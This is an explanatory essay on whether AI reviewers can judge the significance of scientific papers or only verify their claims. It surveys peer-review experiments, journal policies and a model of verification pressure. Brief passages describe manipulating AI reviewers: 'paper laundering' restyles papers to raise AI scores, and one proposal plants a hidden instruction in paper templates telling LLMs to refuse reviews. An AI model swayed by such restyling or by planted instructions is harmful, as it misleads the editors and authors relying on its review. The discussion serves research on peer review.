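# Can AI Judge the Significance of Scientific Papers, or Only Check Their Claims?

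## What do reviewers judge in a paper, and how well do people do it?

In peer review, scientific journals and conferences ask researchers in a field to assess a paper before deciding whether to publish it. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can read and write prose, code and mathematics, now do some of this work. An AI reviewer is an LLM, often with search and code tools, that writes a review of a paper or scores it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) mentions a large trial in which the AI conference AAAI-26 ran AI reviewers on all 22,977 submissions to its main track.

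Many researchers welcome LLMs as checkers of a paper's claims but want people to keep deciding whether the paper matters. Arguments about this view (the verify-not-judge position) often confuse three questions: whether LLMs can judge how much a paper matters, whether they should, and whether anyone can check a paper without judging it. The answers to all three depend on what reviewers judge and how reliably they judge it.

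*A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (Dougherty and Kiesler, 2026) lists three jobs for a review: to verify that the claims have support, to decide whether the paper is good enough for the venue, and to help the authors improve it. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, is typical of how large venues organise this. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the conference's 2021 round, in which reviewers and chairs were unpaid. Nearly every paper had at least three reviewers, who each wrote a report and scored the paper from 1 to 10. The authors had a week to reply. An area chair then weighed the reports and recommended a decision, and more senior chairs settled the borderline cases.

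### Correctness, originality, significance and depth

Correctness means that a paper's methods, reasoning and evidence support its claims; some institutions call it soundness or rigour. Originality, or novelty, is how far a paper's ideas, methods or findings differ from earlier work. Significance is how much the paper would matter to its field or beyond if its claims were correct, so a reviewer can call a paper both significant and wrong. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) included the same condition in the definition they gave an LLM referee in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*

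A paper can be correct but trivial. For example, a hypothetical paper might report the boiling point of salt water at forty concentrations that fall between those in standard tables, measured with calibrated instruments and given proper error bars. All its claims would be correct, and the numbers would technically be new, but anyone who needed one could already have read it off the existing curve.

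A second paper might report that a cheap, familiar drug halves deaths from sepsis. If that is right, hospitals everywhere should change how they treat sepsis. But the doctors in the study chose who got the drug and tended to give it to patients who were less ill, so the lower death rate may have nothing to do with the drug. The sepsis paper is important but flawed. A reviewer who had to give each paper a single score out of ten might give both a five, for opposite reasons.

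Depth is harder to define. A deep result explains why something holds, or connects things that nobody had connected before. A routine result can be just as true while adding little to anyone's understanding. Deep results are often significant, but a paper can have either quality without much of the other. For example, a properly randomised trial of the sepsis drug could save many lives without explaining anything about sepsis.

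"Significance" also has a narrower use, for the comments inside a review. Kim and colleagues asked scientists to rate individual criticisms, and a criticism counted as significant if acting on it would meaningfully improve the paper. "The doctors chose the patients" is a significant criticism of the sepsis paper and a complaint about its typos is not, but neither rating measures how much a treatment for sepsis matters. An AI reviewer could therefore rank criticisms well and still be very bad at ranking papers.

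### Institutions that separated these judgements before LLMs

The core principle of the journal PLOS ONE, restated in PLOS's *Editorial Highlight* (2013), is to publish every sound paper whatever its perceived importance. PLOS ONE's *Journal Information* lists seven criteria, among them a high technical standard of analysis and conclusions that follow from the data. The originality requirement is limited: the research must be original and the results must not have appeared elsewhere. The salt-water paper would probably meet the criteria, but the sepsis paper, as written, would not.

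PLOS ONE argued on a 2017 version of the same page that editors' guesses about impact are subjective and can delay work that later proves to be major, so readers should judge importance after publication. Soundness alone is not a low bar. The journal accepted 48% of papers submitted in the first half of 2020 and 31% in the first half of 2023, although its grounds for rejection also include ethics and reporting standards.

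The journal eLife kept both judgements and gave each its own scale. Instead of accepting or rejecting papers after review, its editors and reviewers now attach a short assessment that uses a fixed set of defined terms. They can rate findings as useful, valuable, important, fundamental or landmark, and evidence as inadequate, incomplete, solid, convincing, compelling or exceptional. One of eLife's made-up examples resembles the sepsis paper. It describes a "fundamental" discovery about how cells migrate that rests on "inadequate" functional analyses.

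The two ratings change differently when papers are revised. In *The eLife Model*, Adamson compared the first and final versions of 2,051 articles. The evidence rating improved for 43.8% of them, while the significance rating improved for 20.3% and stayed the same for 76.1%. Adamson's explanation is that new experiments can strengthen the support for a claim, whereas a paper's implications depend mostly on the question it set out to answer. This fits the idea that evidence and significance are separate qualities. But the same editors and reviewers gave both ratings, and the rise in significance for a fifth of papers suggests that the two are not fully independent.

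Readers may also misunderstand the terms. preLights' *Finding the right words to evaluate research* summarises an experiment in which only 20% of participants consistently put eLife's significance phrases in the intended order, and only 15% did so for its evidence phrases. Alternative wording raised the figures to over 60% and 67%, so much of the difficulty came from the vocabulary rather than from significance itself.

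The Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national research assessment, grades work on originality, significance and rigour. REF 2014's *Assessment criteria and level definitions* already used these three criteria. REF 2021's *Panel criteria and working methods* (2019) defines significance as the influence that work has had, or could have, on scholarly thought, policy or practice. Rigour covers coherence, integrity and robust methods. Originality means making "an important and innovative contribution", so it partly overlaps with significance. Panels combine all three criteria into a single grade from one star to four, so a paper's grade doesn't show which criterion lowered it. None of these institutions grades depth separately. The REF comes nearest, because its medical and life-science panels list "contribution to theory-building" among the marks of quality.

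Grades from the next round will inform about £2 billion of research funding a year, according to REF 2029 (2026), which published its final criteria on 11 November 2026. For the first time, all four main panels share one set of quality definitions. Research outputs such as papers count for 55% of the assessment under REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), and expert panels still make the judgments.

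The machine-learning conference NeurIPS made a similar distinction on its 2014 review form. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the conference that year, reproduce the instructions in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Reviewers scored a paper's quality from 1 to 10 and separately judged, yes or no, whether it might have a major impact. The instructions warned that a technically strong paper might lead to little further research, while a paper with too little evaluation might open a new line of work.

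### How an LLM produces a review and a score

An LLM writes text one small piece at a time. It computes how likely each possible next piece is, given all the text so far, and then picks one, usually with some randomness. To get a review, someone gives the LLM the paper and instructions. The LLM generates the score in the same way as any other text, so a second run can produce a different score. Researchers therefore average the scores from several runs.

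Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a three-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, a recommendation, scores from 0 to 10 for originality, significance, correctness and exposition, and an overall score out of 100. They repeated this in four fresh sessions per paper. The overall scores for finance papers clustered around 81.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so a score of 82 is informative only when compared with other papers' scores.

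Studies vary widely in how much of a paper they give the model. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) used scores that ChatGPT models produced from titles and abstracts alone. A model with only that text can notice a claim of novelty but can't verify it. By contrast, Kim and colleagues gave their AI reviewers the full text, supplementary files, figures and submitted code. Each reviewer could raise at most five criticisms and had to support them with evidence, such as quotations from the paper or lines of its code.

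### How often two committees agree

The best evidence on how reliable reviewers are comes from two experiments at NeurIPS. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs, Beygelzimer and colleagues, repeated the experiment with more papers and did not tell the committees.

| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
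| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees disagreed on only a quarter of all papers, even though each rejected half of those the other accepted, because both rejected most submissions. The 2021 total also includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews; without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. Still, the committees did much better than chance. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, each would have rejected about 77% of the papers the other accepted.

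The 2014 experiment had a small sample, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range for the share of accepted papers that would survive a second committee at roughly 38% to 64%. In the 2021 experiment, some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy had the better scores. But the two results are close, and a later estimate that needs no duplicate papers supports them. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees for ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and its figure for 2021 matched the 23.0% measured at NeurIPS.

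In the 2021 feedback, committees disagreed about correctness as well as significance, which complicates the verify-not-judge position. Chairs commented on 99 of the 203 disputed papers, and 48% of their responses described a borderline paper that could have gone either way. Some disputes were about the value of the contribution or how serious its limitations were. Others show that people are also unreliable checkers, because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or close earlier work that the other had missed.

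Agreement was worst on which accepted papers to highlight, the part of the process where significance counts most. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks or short "spotlight" presentations, partly for their interest to a broad audience. The two 2021 committees chose 29 and 25 such papers and had three in common, only 8% better than chance by the chairs' measure. Some of this disagreement is expected, because a stricter cutoff on noisy scores lowers agreement whatever the scores measure.

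In a companion survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, even co-authors disagreed with each other about a third of the time when they ranked their joint papers by scientific contribution.

### What reviewers' scores predicted

Cortes and Lawrence went back to the 2014 scores to find out where the disagreement came from. They split each score into three parts:

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

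Here $y_{i,j}$ is the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$. The term $f_i$ is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, $b_j$ is how generous or harsh reviewer $j$ is in general, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is the part of reviewer $j$'s opinion of paper $i$ that the other reviewers don't share. Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28 for $f_i$, 0.24 for $b_j$ and 1.27 for $\epsilon_{i,j}$. After correcting for general harshness, half of the variation in scores comes from opinions that only one reviewer holds.

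Cortes and Lawrence call that half "subjective". The label is a little too broad, since $\epsilon$ includes the judgment of a reviewer who alone spots a broken proof as well as that of a reviewer who just dislikes the topic. Their simulation with these numbers predicted that a second committee would accept about 63% of the accepted papers, but the actual figure was about 50%. The small sample could explain the gap, and so could a larger share of private opinion than the model estimated.

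They then looked up how many citations the papers had after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, quality scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of the same size). Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. However, accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores pushes any correlation towards zero. Still, the most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

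The separate impact judgement comes closest to directly testing whether people can judge significance. Among accepted papers, it correlated with citations at 0.16, somewhat better than the quality score did. But the two committees' impact scores correlated with each other at only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for quality. Some of that difference arises because a yes-or-no question carries less information than a ten-point scale. The best predictor of citations was reviewers' stated confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and later readers more likely to cite the paper.

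Reviewers outside machine learning have similar problems, at least on the evidence that Lu and colleagues cite from economics and finance. They cite Welch (2014) for wide disagreement between referees' recommendations on the same paper. They also cite Gans and Shepherd (1994), who collected classic papers that journals had first rejected, as a sign of how badly referees judge importance at the time. These cases show that referees sometimes miss major work, but we can't tell from them how often, because nobody collects the forgettable papers that referees were right to turn down.

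### Why significance has no agreed measure

A test of whether an LLM can judge significance needs something to compare its judgement with, but the definitions of significance differ. Lu and colleagues' definition is about the importance of the question and the size of the contribution. The NeurIPS definition includes whether other people are likely to build on the work, and the REF's includes effects on policy and practice. eLife's scale is largely about breadth, and a finding that matters beyond one subfield ranks above one that matters only within it. A paper that settled an old dispute among forty specialists could rank high on one of these and low on another. In practice, researchers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for significance.

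Acceptance by a journal or conference is the most convenient proxy for significance, and Lu and colleagues use it in their finance study. It reflects the judgement of people who know the field and had to make a decision. But it mixes significance with correctness, clarity and fit, and about half of the papers NeurIPS accepted got in partly because of which committee reviewed them. For this reason, Kim and colleagues call agreement with human verdicts a fragile benchmark. The average scores of the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 correlated at 0.59, so an LLM whose scores correlated that closely with one committee's would match it as well as a second committee of experts did.

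**Citations** are countable and come from the whole research community instead of three reviewers. They take years to build up, and they miss uptake in industry, public policy and education, which Cortes and Lawrence list in a footnote. They also reflect things other than significance, including good prose if the suspicion about reviewer confidence is right. REF 2021's medical and life-science panels treated citations as only part of the evidence of academic significance, which seems about right. Studies in which LLMs predict citations inherit all of these faults.

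**Expert ratings** are the most direct proxy, because a specialist judges how much the paper matters. But they are expensive, and specialists disagree. The REF had the largest collection, but it deleted its scores for individual articles as part of its privacy policy. Kousha and Thelwall therefore had to use each department's average, which is an imprecise measure of any one paper. eLife publishes ratings of individual articles, but 79% of the first versions in Adamson's data were rated either "valuable" or "important", which are adjacent levels on the scale.

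**Prizes** are awarded with hindsight, and few people would dispute that Nobel-winning work mattered. Kousha and Thelwall describe a 2025 experiment by Huang and colleagues that compared Nobel Prize papers with other work by the same laureates and with random papers, to test whether LLMs could distinguish levels of originality. But prizes go to very few papers, often long after publication, and an LLM may well have read about the famous ones during training. Prizes also don't help reviewers with the choice that takes most of their time, between two competent papers that will never win one.

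## Who argues that AI should verify science and not judge it?

*AI Should Verify, Not Judge, Scientific Work*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), states the verify-not-judge position most plainly. Position papers argue for a view and need not report new results. This one argues that LLM tools should verify claims and improve papers, not replace peer review. Their main users would be authors, before submission. Reviewers would then receive better papers and review them faster.

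The argument that AI should verify science and not judge it appeals to the values of peer review and the scientific process. A better model would resolve complaints about what LLMs get wrong, but it might not resolve an objection based on values. Most people who take this position make both kinds of argument, often without saying when they move from "AI cannot judge" to "AI should not judge".

### Who runs the checks, and when

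The practical argument for giving the tools to authors is that an author who learns in time that an experiment used the wrong baseline can rerun it, while a reviewer can only report the problem. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) recommends letting authors in computer architecture, the field that designs processors, use AI feedback if they disclose it, while keeping the ban on AI use by reviewers. In its case study of 20 papers, AI reviews covered a significant fraction of the issues human reviewers had raised, along with some they had not. The study offers no remedy for the incentive behind the overload. Submissions will keep climbing as long as authorship earns more credit than reviewing.

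A reviewer learns nothing from a check that only the author sees. The sepsis paper's author could run such a tool, read that the doctors had chosen the patients, and submit anyway with a smoother paragraph on limitations. Authors can also use the tools to practise for review. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rewrite papers and found that changing the style, but not the scientific results, could significantly raise the scores that AI reviewers gave them. They call this paper laundering. A tool that returns a score out of ten encourages it, but if the tool instead reports that a program crashed, authors will find it harder to improve the result without fixing the program.

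Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Responsibly Adopt LLMs in the Peer Review Process?*, want the conference to run the checks instead. Their main proposal is a reproducibility stage after the chairs reject plainly unsuitable papers and before reviewers receive the rest. LLM agents, which are models that can take actions such as running code, would test whether the submitted code is complete and runs. The agents would also write their own version of the method from the paper's text alone, to test how clear the description is. They would then run both versions with the paper's settings and compare the results with the reported ones. Reviewers would get a report of all this, including the choices the agents had to make where the paper was vague.

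Choi and colleagues add two smaller jobs for AI agents, which would check whether cited works support the sentences that cite them and flag papers that need an ethics review. People would keep "full responsibility for evaluating novelty, significance, and scientific contribution". One reason is that LLM reviews often lack expertise and may fail to recognise that a contribution matters. Another is that a conference picks a particular reviewer to get that person's view, and loses that view if every reviewer consults the same model. Choi and colleagues even suggest, in a footnote, that conferences hide an instruction in their paper templates telling LLMs to refuse to write reviews.

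Software did narrow checks long before LLMs. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues mention Statcheck, a program that finds errors in reported statistics, and the GRIM test, which found inconsistent averages in about half of the psychology articles researchers tried it on. Those checks have clear answers, but some of the tasks that Choi and colleagues describe as objective and rule-based are less clear-cut. Unlike whether code runs, whether a citation is relevant is partly a matter of opinion. When the agents' version of a method fails to match the reported result, someone has to decide whether the error is in the paper or in the agents' work.

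### A short brief for people and a long appendix for machines

More radically, Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers should mostly ignore how well a manuscript is written. Polished writing used to be evidence of months of work, but AI can now produce it without that work, so in Kostakos's view it no longer separates good research from bad.

Under the proposal, a submission would consist of a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length. People would review only the brief, judging whether the pursuit is worthwhile, whether the approach is convincing and whether the likely gains justify the effort. Models would recompute the statistics in the appendix, rerun the code and query the data again. Reviewers would see the resulting checklist next to the brief, and a paper would have to pass both the human review and the automated checks. Kostakos points to *Nature* and *Science*,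 which already pair a short main text with a long supplement and whose editors judge importance from the main text. Machine-learning conferences also combine short papers with unlimited appendices, but their reviewing crisis is as bad as any other field's. Kostakos says this is because they shortened the text without changing what reviewers do with it.

Kostakos expects AI to end up both writing and reviewing most papers, but argues more broadly that humans should still set the direction of research. A loop like that could improve very quickly, but it needs a standard for what counts as an improvement, which machine-learning researchers call a reward function, and Kostakos wants human reviewers to supply it. Somebody has to set priorities in any case, because AI can generate far more project ideas than there is energy and computing power to run.

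One objection Kostakos answers is that the scheme rewards "coolness", because people would grade a pitch without reading the methods in the appendix. Kostakos replies that an appealing brief still fails if its claims don't trace back to a sound appendix, and that rerunning an analysis tests rigour better than a tired reviewer's skim of the methods section. This is true of many errors, but not of the one in the sepsis paper. A model that recomputed the paper's statistics would find the same lower death rate every time, because the flaw is in how the patients came to receive the drug. A reviewer asking "is the approach convincing?" could catch it, but only if the brief mentions who chose the patients.

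Another objection is that reviewers would feed the brief to a model. Kostakos thinks they probably do this already with twenty-page papers, and that someone with a few questions to answer about a short text has more reason to do the work in person, but this is more a hope than an argument. Kostakos also doesn't discuss the problem with putting related work in the appendix. Reviewers need the comparison with earlier research to judge originality, and it would be in the half of the submission that people don't review.

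Kostakos accepts two objections. The first is that "worthwhile" is more subjective than the criteria it would replace, but reviewers already present their taste as a judgement of soundness, and authors can contest a judgement more easily when it is stated openly. The second is that a model might choose a field's goals as rationally as people can. Kostakos replies that the choice depends more on values than on rationality, and that the people it affects should make it.

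This argument from authority applies only to the part of judging significance that depends on values. Another part is forecasting. How many hospitals would adopt the sepsis drug, and how many patients it would save, are questions of fact that a model could in principle answer better than a committee. Whether sepsis deserves the money more than dementia does is a question of values. Even on that question, most of the people who must live with the outcome are patients, and conference reviewers don't represent them. A field could also vote on its priorities and then have a model apply them to ten thousand briefs. People would still have chosen the goals, so it is unclear what Kostakos could object to.

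*Ignore the Writing* also describes these judgement calls as the ones "at which machines are worst and humans best". It offers no evidence for this and, by design, cites no sources. The NeurIPS committees agreed on which papers to highlight at a rate close to chance, which suggests that people are not very good at these calls.

Kostakos leaves open how many people should judge each brief. Dougherty and Kiesler wonder whether one human expert would be enough to judge significance and guard against the AI's biases if a machine can handle verification. The variances that Cortes and Lawrence estimated at NeurIPS 2014 suggest that more reviewers are still useful. Opinion that reviewers share makes up only half of the variation in one reviewer's scores, but about 75% of the variation in the average of three reviewers' scores (1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3)). Those scores were for overall quality, and the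 separate impact judgements agreed less well, so significance is probably the judgement least suited to a single reviewer.

### A model of checking under pressure

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, argue from capacity. In their view the danger is that claims arrive faster than anyone can check them, so that reviewers fall back on proxies such as small benchmark gains or an air of technical depth. They call the imbalance verification pressure:

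$$\Lambda = \frac{R \, C}{B}$$

Here $R$ is the number of claims that arrive in a given period, $C$ is the effort needed to get decisive evidence about one claim, and $B$ is how much checking the community can do in that period. $C$ is calculated as the effort a check takes divided by how far it settles the question. A long proof may take months to check, but the answer is then close to final. A simulation takes little effort to run, but if it resembles the real system poorly, it settles little, so $C$ can still be high.

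Suppose 100 claims arrive each month, each takes four hours to check, and reviewers have 100 hours. Then $\Lambda = 4$, and reviewers can check a quarter of the claims. In general, they check a share $q = \min(1, 1/\Lambda)$.

Each paper has a true value $T$. When reviewers check a paper, the model gives it a score of $T$. When they don't, it gets $T + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is an error that comes from polish, luck or gaming and is unrelated to $T$. You and colleagues combine the two cases by averaging them:

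$$S = qT + (1-q)(T + \Delta) = T + (1-q)\Delta$$

Let $r$ be the variance of $\Delta$ divided by the variance of $T$, so that a large $r$ means that errors swamp real differences between papers. Because $\Delta$ is independent of $T$, the covariance of $S$ and $T$ is just the variance of $T$, and the variance of $S$ is larger than that by a factor of $1 + (1-q)^2 r$. The correlation between score and true value is therefore

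$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1-q)^2 r}}$$

With $r = 1$, a pressure of 4 gives a correlation of 0.80. Halving the pressure to 2, for example by doubling the checking capacity, raises the correlation to 0.89. As a field matures and real improvements shrink, $r$ grows and the same amount of checking achieves less.

The practical lesson is to build LLMs that run experiments, which raise $q$, rather than LLMs trained to predict reviewers' scores, which learn to copy the output of an overloaded system and do not raise it. You et al. give the example of a paper that reports a gain of 0.5 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. An LLM that imitates reviewers writes a plausible review that praises the novelty and complains about missing citations, while an LLM that audits the paper retrains the system from several random starting points to see whether the gain persists.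 They also propose that authors name one primary claim with a plan for verifying it, and that venues audit a random sample of accepted papers.

The second half of the model is about authors. An author puts a share $e$ of their effort into work that would survive careful checking and the rest into looking good. The payoff is

$$f(e) + (1-q)\gamma(1-e)$$

where $f$ is the reward for real work, with diminishing returns, and $\gamma$ is how well polish pays when nobody checks. The author does best where one more hour of either kind pays the same, which is where $f'(e) = (1-q)\gamma$. If $(1-q)\gamma$ is at least as large as $f'(0)$, even the first hour of real work pays no better than an hour of polish, and the author's best choice is to do no real work at all. You and colleagues call this incentive collapse.

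As a made-up example, let $f(e) = 2e - e^2$, so that the marginal reward for real work starts at 2, and let reviewers check a quarter of papers. If $\gamma = 1$, the author puts 62.5% of their effort into real work. If AI writing tools raise $\gamma$ to 3, then $(1-q)\gamma$ is 2.25, which exceeds 2, so real effort falls to zero. If reviewers then check half of all papers, real effort rises to 25%.

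The collapse condition doesn't contain $r$, so a venue's scores could track true value closely even while its authors were losing their reasons to do real work. You et al. therefore distrust prestige as a sign of a venue's health. They also call collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if checking capacity stays fixed while the number of claims and the ease of mimicry grow exponentially.

A flood of papers alone is not enough to cause this collapse. However many claims arrive, $(1-q)\gamma$ can't exceed $\gamma$. In the example with $\gamma = 1$, the author still puts half of their effort into real work when nobody checks anything. Collapse requires the reward for polish to keep growing, and Kostakos gives a reason to doubt that it will. If every manuscript is equally fluent, fluency gives none of them an advantage. Other proxies, such as a benchmark score tuned over hundreds of attempts,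 could still be rewarded. Whether collapse is inevitable depends on which kind of proxy reviewers fall back on, which the model doesn't specify.

### What the model assumes about a check

The averaging step is also questionable. Under the model's stated assumption, reviewers check a paper with probability $q$ and otherwise rely on a proxy, so the full error remains in unchecked papers and none remains in checked ones. The variance of the error across all papers is therefore $(1-q)\text{Var}(\Delta)$, and the term in the formula for $S$ should be $(1-q)r$, without the square. The formula would be right if reviewers checked the same fraction of every paper and each check removed that fraction of the error. The correction has some support in a footnote by You and colleagues, who point out that decisions happen once per paper, so proxy noise does not average out.

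| Pressure $\Lambda$ | Share checked | Correlation as published ($r = 1$) | Correlation if each paper is either checked or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.73 |

More checking helps under either formula, so the argument still holds, but a venue needs much more checking under the corrected one. To reach a correlation of 0.9 with $r = 1$, reviewers would have to check about 52% of papers under the published formula and about 77% under the corrected one. Halving the pressure from 4 to 2 raises the correlation by 0.09 under the published formula and 0.06 under the corrected one.

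The larger problem is that the model assumes checking a paper reveals $T$, but $T$ includes qualities the checks can't test. In mathematics, You and colleagues say, $T$ corresponds to "correctness and conceptual novelty", and in empirical work to validity, robustness and generality. The checks they propose, such as rerunning code, varying random seeds and searching for counterexamples, can expose a false theorem or a fragile result. They can't show that a result is new in an interesting way, let alone that anyone should care, and the salt-water paper would pass all of them.

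To see how much this matters, suppose that $T$, a paper's value, is the sum of its correctness and its significance, that the two are independent and vary equally, and that checking reveals only correctness. Suppose also that reviewers' errors about significance vary as much as significance itself, which is roughly how noisy individual scores were at NeurIPS in 2014. Then even if reviewers checked every claim in every paper, the correlation between score and value would be about 0.82, not the 1 that the published model gives, and faster checking couldn't raise it. The model is a good argument for verification, but it doesn't address who should judge significance, or how. You and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that real reviewing involves several kinds of judgement, which they represent with a single number.

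Checking may not fully show whether a claim is correct either. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a procedure for checking AI-produced research. It points out that a passing check certifies the artefact the software examined, not the author's claim, and that no procedure can decide in general whether the two match. In a small trial, its tools proved an ambiguous claim on one reading and refuted it on the other. A person has to say which reading the author meant.

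Checks can also become a formality. As an example, You and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 in which an LLM assistant helped authors complete the conference's checklist. The assistant improved compliance, but authors could game it with fabricated justifications. From this, You and colleagues conclude that a check should produce something people can inspect, such as a log from a program that actually ran.

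### Those who want more AI, and those who want none

The best evidence for letting AI write whole reviews comes from the AAAI-26 trial. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the system used code and web search to review every paper in under 24 hours. A survey of authors, reviewers and chairs drew 5,834 responses, and respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy and suggestions for further research. Some valued an impartial review as a safeguard against erratic or malicious human reviewers. The survey was optional, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented. Checking technical accuracy is also part of verification, so someone who thinks AI should verify papers but not judge them could accept that result.

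Wei, Holt and colleagues (2025), in *The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem*, want AI used throughout peer review to check facts, guide reviewers, help authors and support area chairs in their decisions. Their talk directly followed the one by Baumann and colleagues in ICML's *Oral 3E Peer Review & Mechanism Design* session on 7 July 2026. Both groups say that LLMs should not replace human judgement, and they differ mostly on how soon, and how close to the decision, the models should be used. The blog post *let papers flow* backs a "machine-first, human-governed" pipeline and praises it for having no "sovereign AI judge". But the machine's first pass would include placing a paper in the literature, which is most of the work of judging originality.

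Baumann and colleagues object to AI-written reviews in general, and their evidence is about today's systems. Besides laundering, they found what they call a hivemind effect. AI reviews from the ICLR 2026 conference were far more alike than human ones, both for a single paper and across papers. Kim and colleagues also found that two AI reviewers of papers in Nature-family journals made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. They would therefore add AI reviewers to a human panel but not replace the panel.

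Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend supervised AI assistance by arguing that it should be compared with what human reviewers actually do, and reviewers' record on checking is poor. They cite a 1998 experiment in which researchers planted eight weaknesses in a manuscript. Reviewers found two on average, and 16% found none. This is a strong reason to let machines help with verification. The result doesn't extend to significance, because nobody can plant a known amount of importance in a paper and count how many reviewers notice it.

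Some researchers want LLMs kept out of reviewing altogether because they worry about confidentiality, hidden biases and perfunctory reviews. One aim of ICML's *LLM Policy* for 2026 is to respect authors who don't want LLMs to read their papers. You et al. call abstinence "a strategy for certain defeat", because human capacity stays fixed while claims multiply. But a venue could raise $B$ by paying reviewers, or cut $R$ by limiting how many papers each author submits, without using an LLM. Their argument also doesn't address authors who object on grounds of consent. It is more persuasive against anyone who would ban AI from reviewing and change nothing else.

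*Rejoinder* (2026) proposes a remedy that relies on people. It replies to commentators on an ICML 2023 experiment that asked authors to rank their own papers, and it proposes cautiously combining those rankings with reviewers' scores. It accepts AI tools as aids but says that venues should not treat them as "independent judges of acceptability", because authors, reviewers and chairs know things about a paper's context that are hard to recover from its text.

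### If a model could judge

If a future LLM could predict better than any committee which papers specialists would still value in ten years, several of the arguments above would no longer hold. Choi and colleagues' worry that LLMs miss significance would no longer apply, nor would most of the point about context. Baumann and colleagues describe AI as "not (yet) fit" to automate judgement without oversight, so a better system could answer their objection, but they would also want proof that it was hard to game and preserved a diversity of views.

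The concern about diversity would partly remain, because even a very accurate model makes some mistakes, and if every venue used the same model, they would all make the same mistakes. At present, a good paper that one committee rejects has a fair chance with the next, because much of the disagreement that makes peer review look arbitrary is specific to individual reviewers.

An earlier abstract of *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* makes another argument, warning that automation puts at risk the skills scientists will need most as AI produces more of the research. A more accurate model would increase that risk, since people would have less reason to practise. But the argument applies to checking as much as to judging, because a student who never looks for the flaw in a proof also loses a skill.

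The argument from accountability has the same difficulty. Dougherty and Kiesler describe judgement as a social process that people can contest and must answer for. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, an ICML position paper about agents that do research, notes that science has always relied on contributors whom others could question and sanction, and that AI agents break this assumption. An AI reviewer breaks it too. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) argues that even if AI became much better than people at verification, accountable people would still have to be involved, because claims enter a shared record for which people and institutions take responsibility. On this view, a person must answer for verification as well as judgement, so accountability alone gives no reason to hand verification to machines and keep judgement for people.

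Human reviewers are not very accountable either. Most are anonymous to the authors, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that only 5.6% of reviews are signed at one ecology journal that gives reviewers the option. The editor usually answers for the decision. An editor who can take responsibility for a decision based on anonymous reports could, it seems, take responsibility for one based partly on an AI's opinion.

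The editor needs something they can explain and defend. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* calls for researchers to be able to understand and contest the evidence, which gives some support to the split between verifying and judging. If an AI reviewer reports that the authors' code gives a different result in four out of five runs, the editor can pass on the logs and the authors can dispute them. If it rates the paper's significance at 6 out of 10, the editor has little to pass on. An AI that gave detailed reasons for its rating, which the authors could rebut point by point, would weaken this argument too.

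## Can LLMs find the errors in a paper and tell which ones matter?

An editor who relies on AI reviewers for verification needs them to find real errors, avoid flagging sound work and show which of their criticisms should affect the decision. In tests published since June 2026, systems built on strong models caught roughly 70% to 90% of known errors, while some older or smaller models caught almost none. Evidence on whether LLMs can tell serious problems from minor ones is scarcer and mixed.

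### How researchers test error-finding

Researchers usually test whether an AI reviewer can find errors by planting one in a paper they assume is sound and checking whether the review names it. The share of planted errors that the reviewer names is its recall. This test has a known right answer, unlike a comparison with human reviews, since one committee can miss an incorrect proof that another finds. But a reviewer can get high recall by flagging everything, so a good test also counts false alarms, ideally on unaltered copies of the same papers.

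In an early test in 2023, Liu and Shah inserted errors by hand into 13 short pieces of scientific writing and checked whether automatic reviews mentioned them, according to Dycke and Gurevych's *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025). Later tests use full papers, and an LLM usually writes the errors. *FLAWS* (2025) has 713 pairs, each with a peer-reviewed paper and an inserted error that undermines one of the paper's key claims. A model gets credit if its ten best guesses include the passage with the error.

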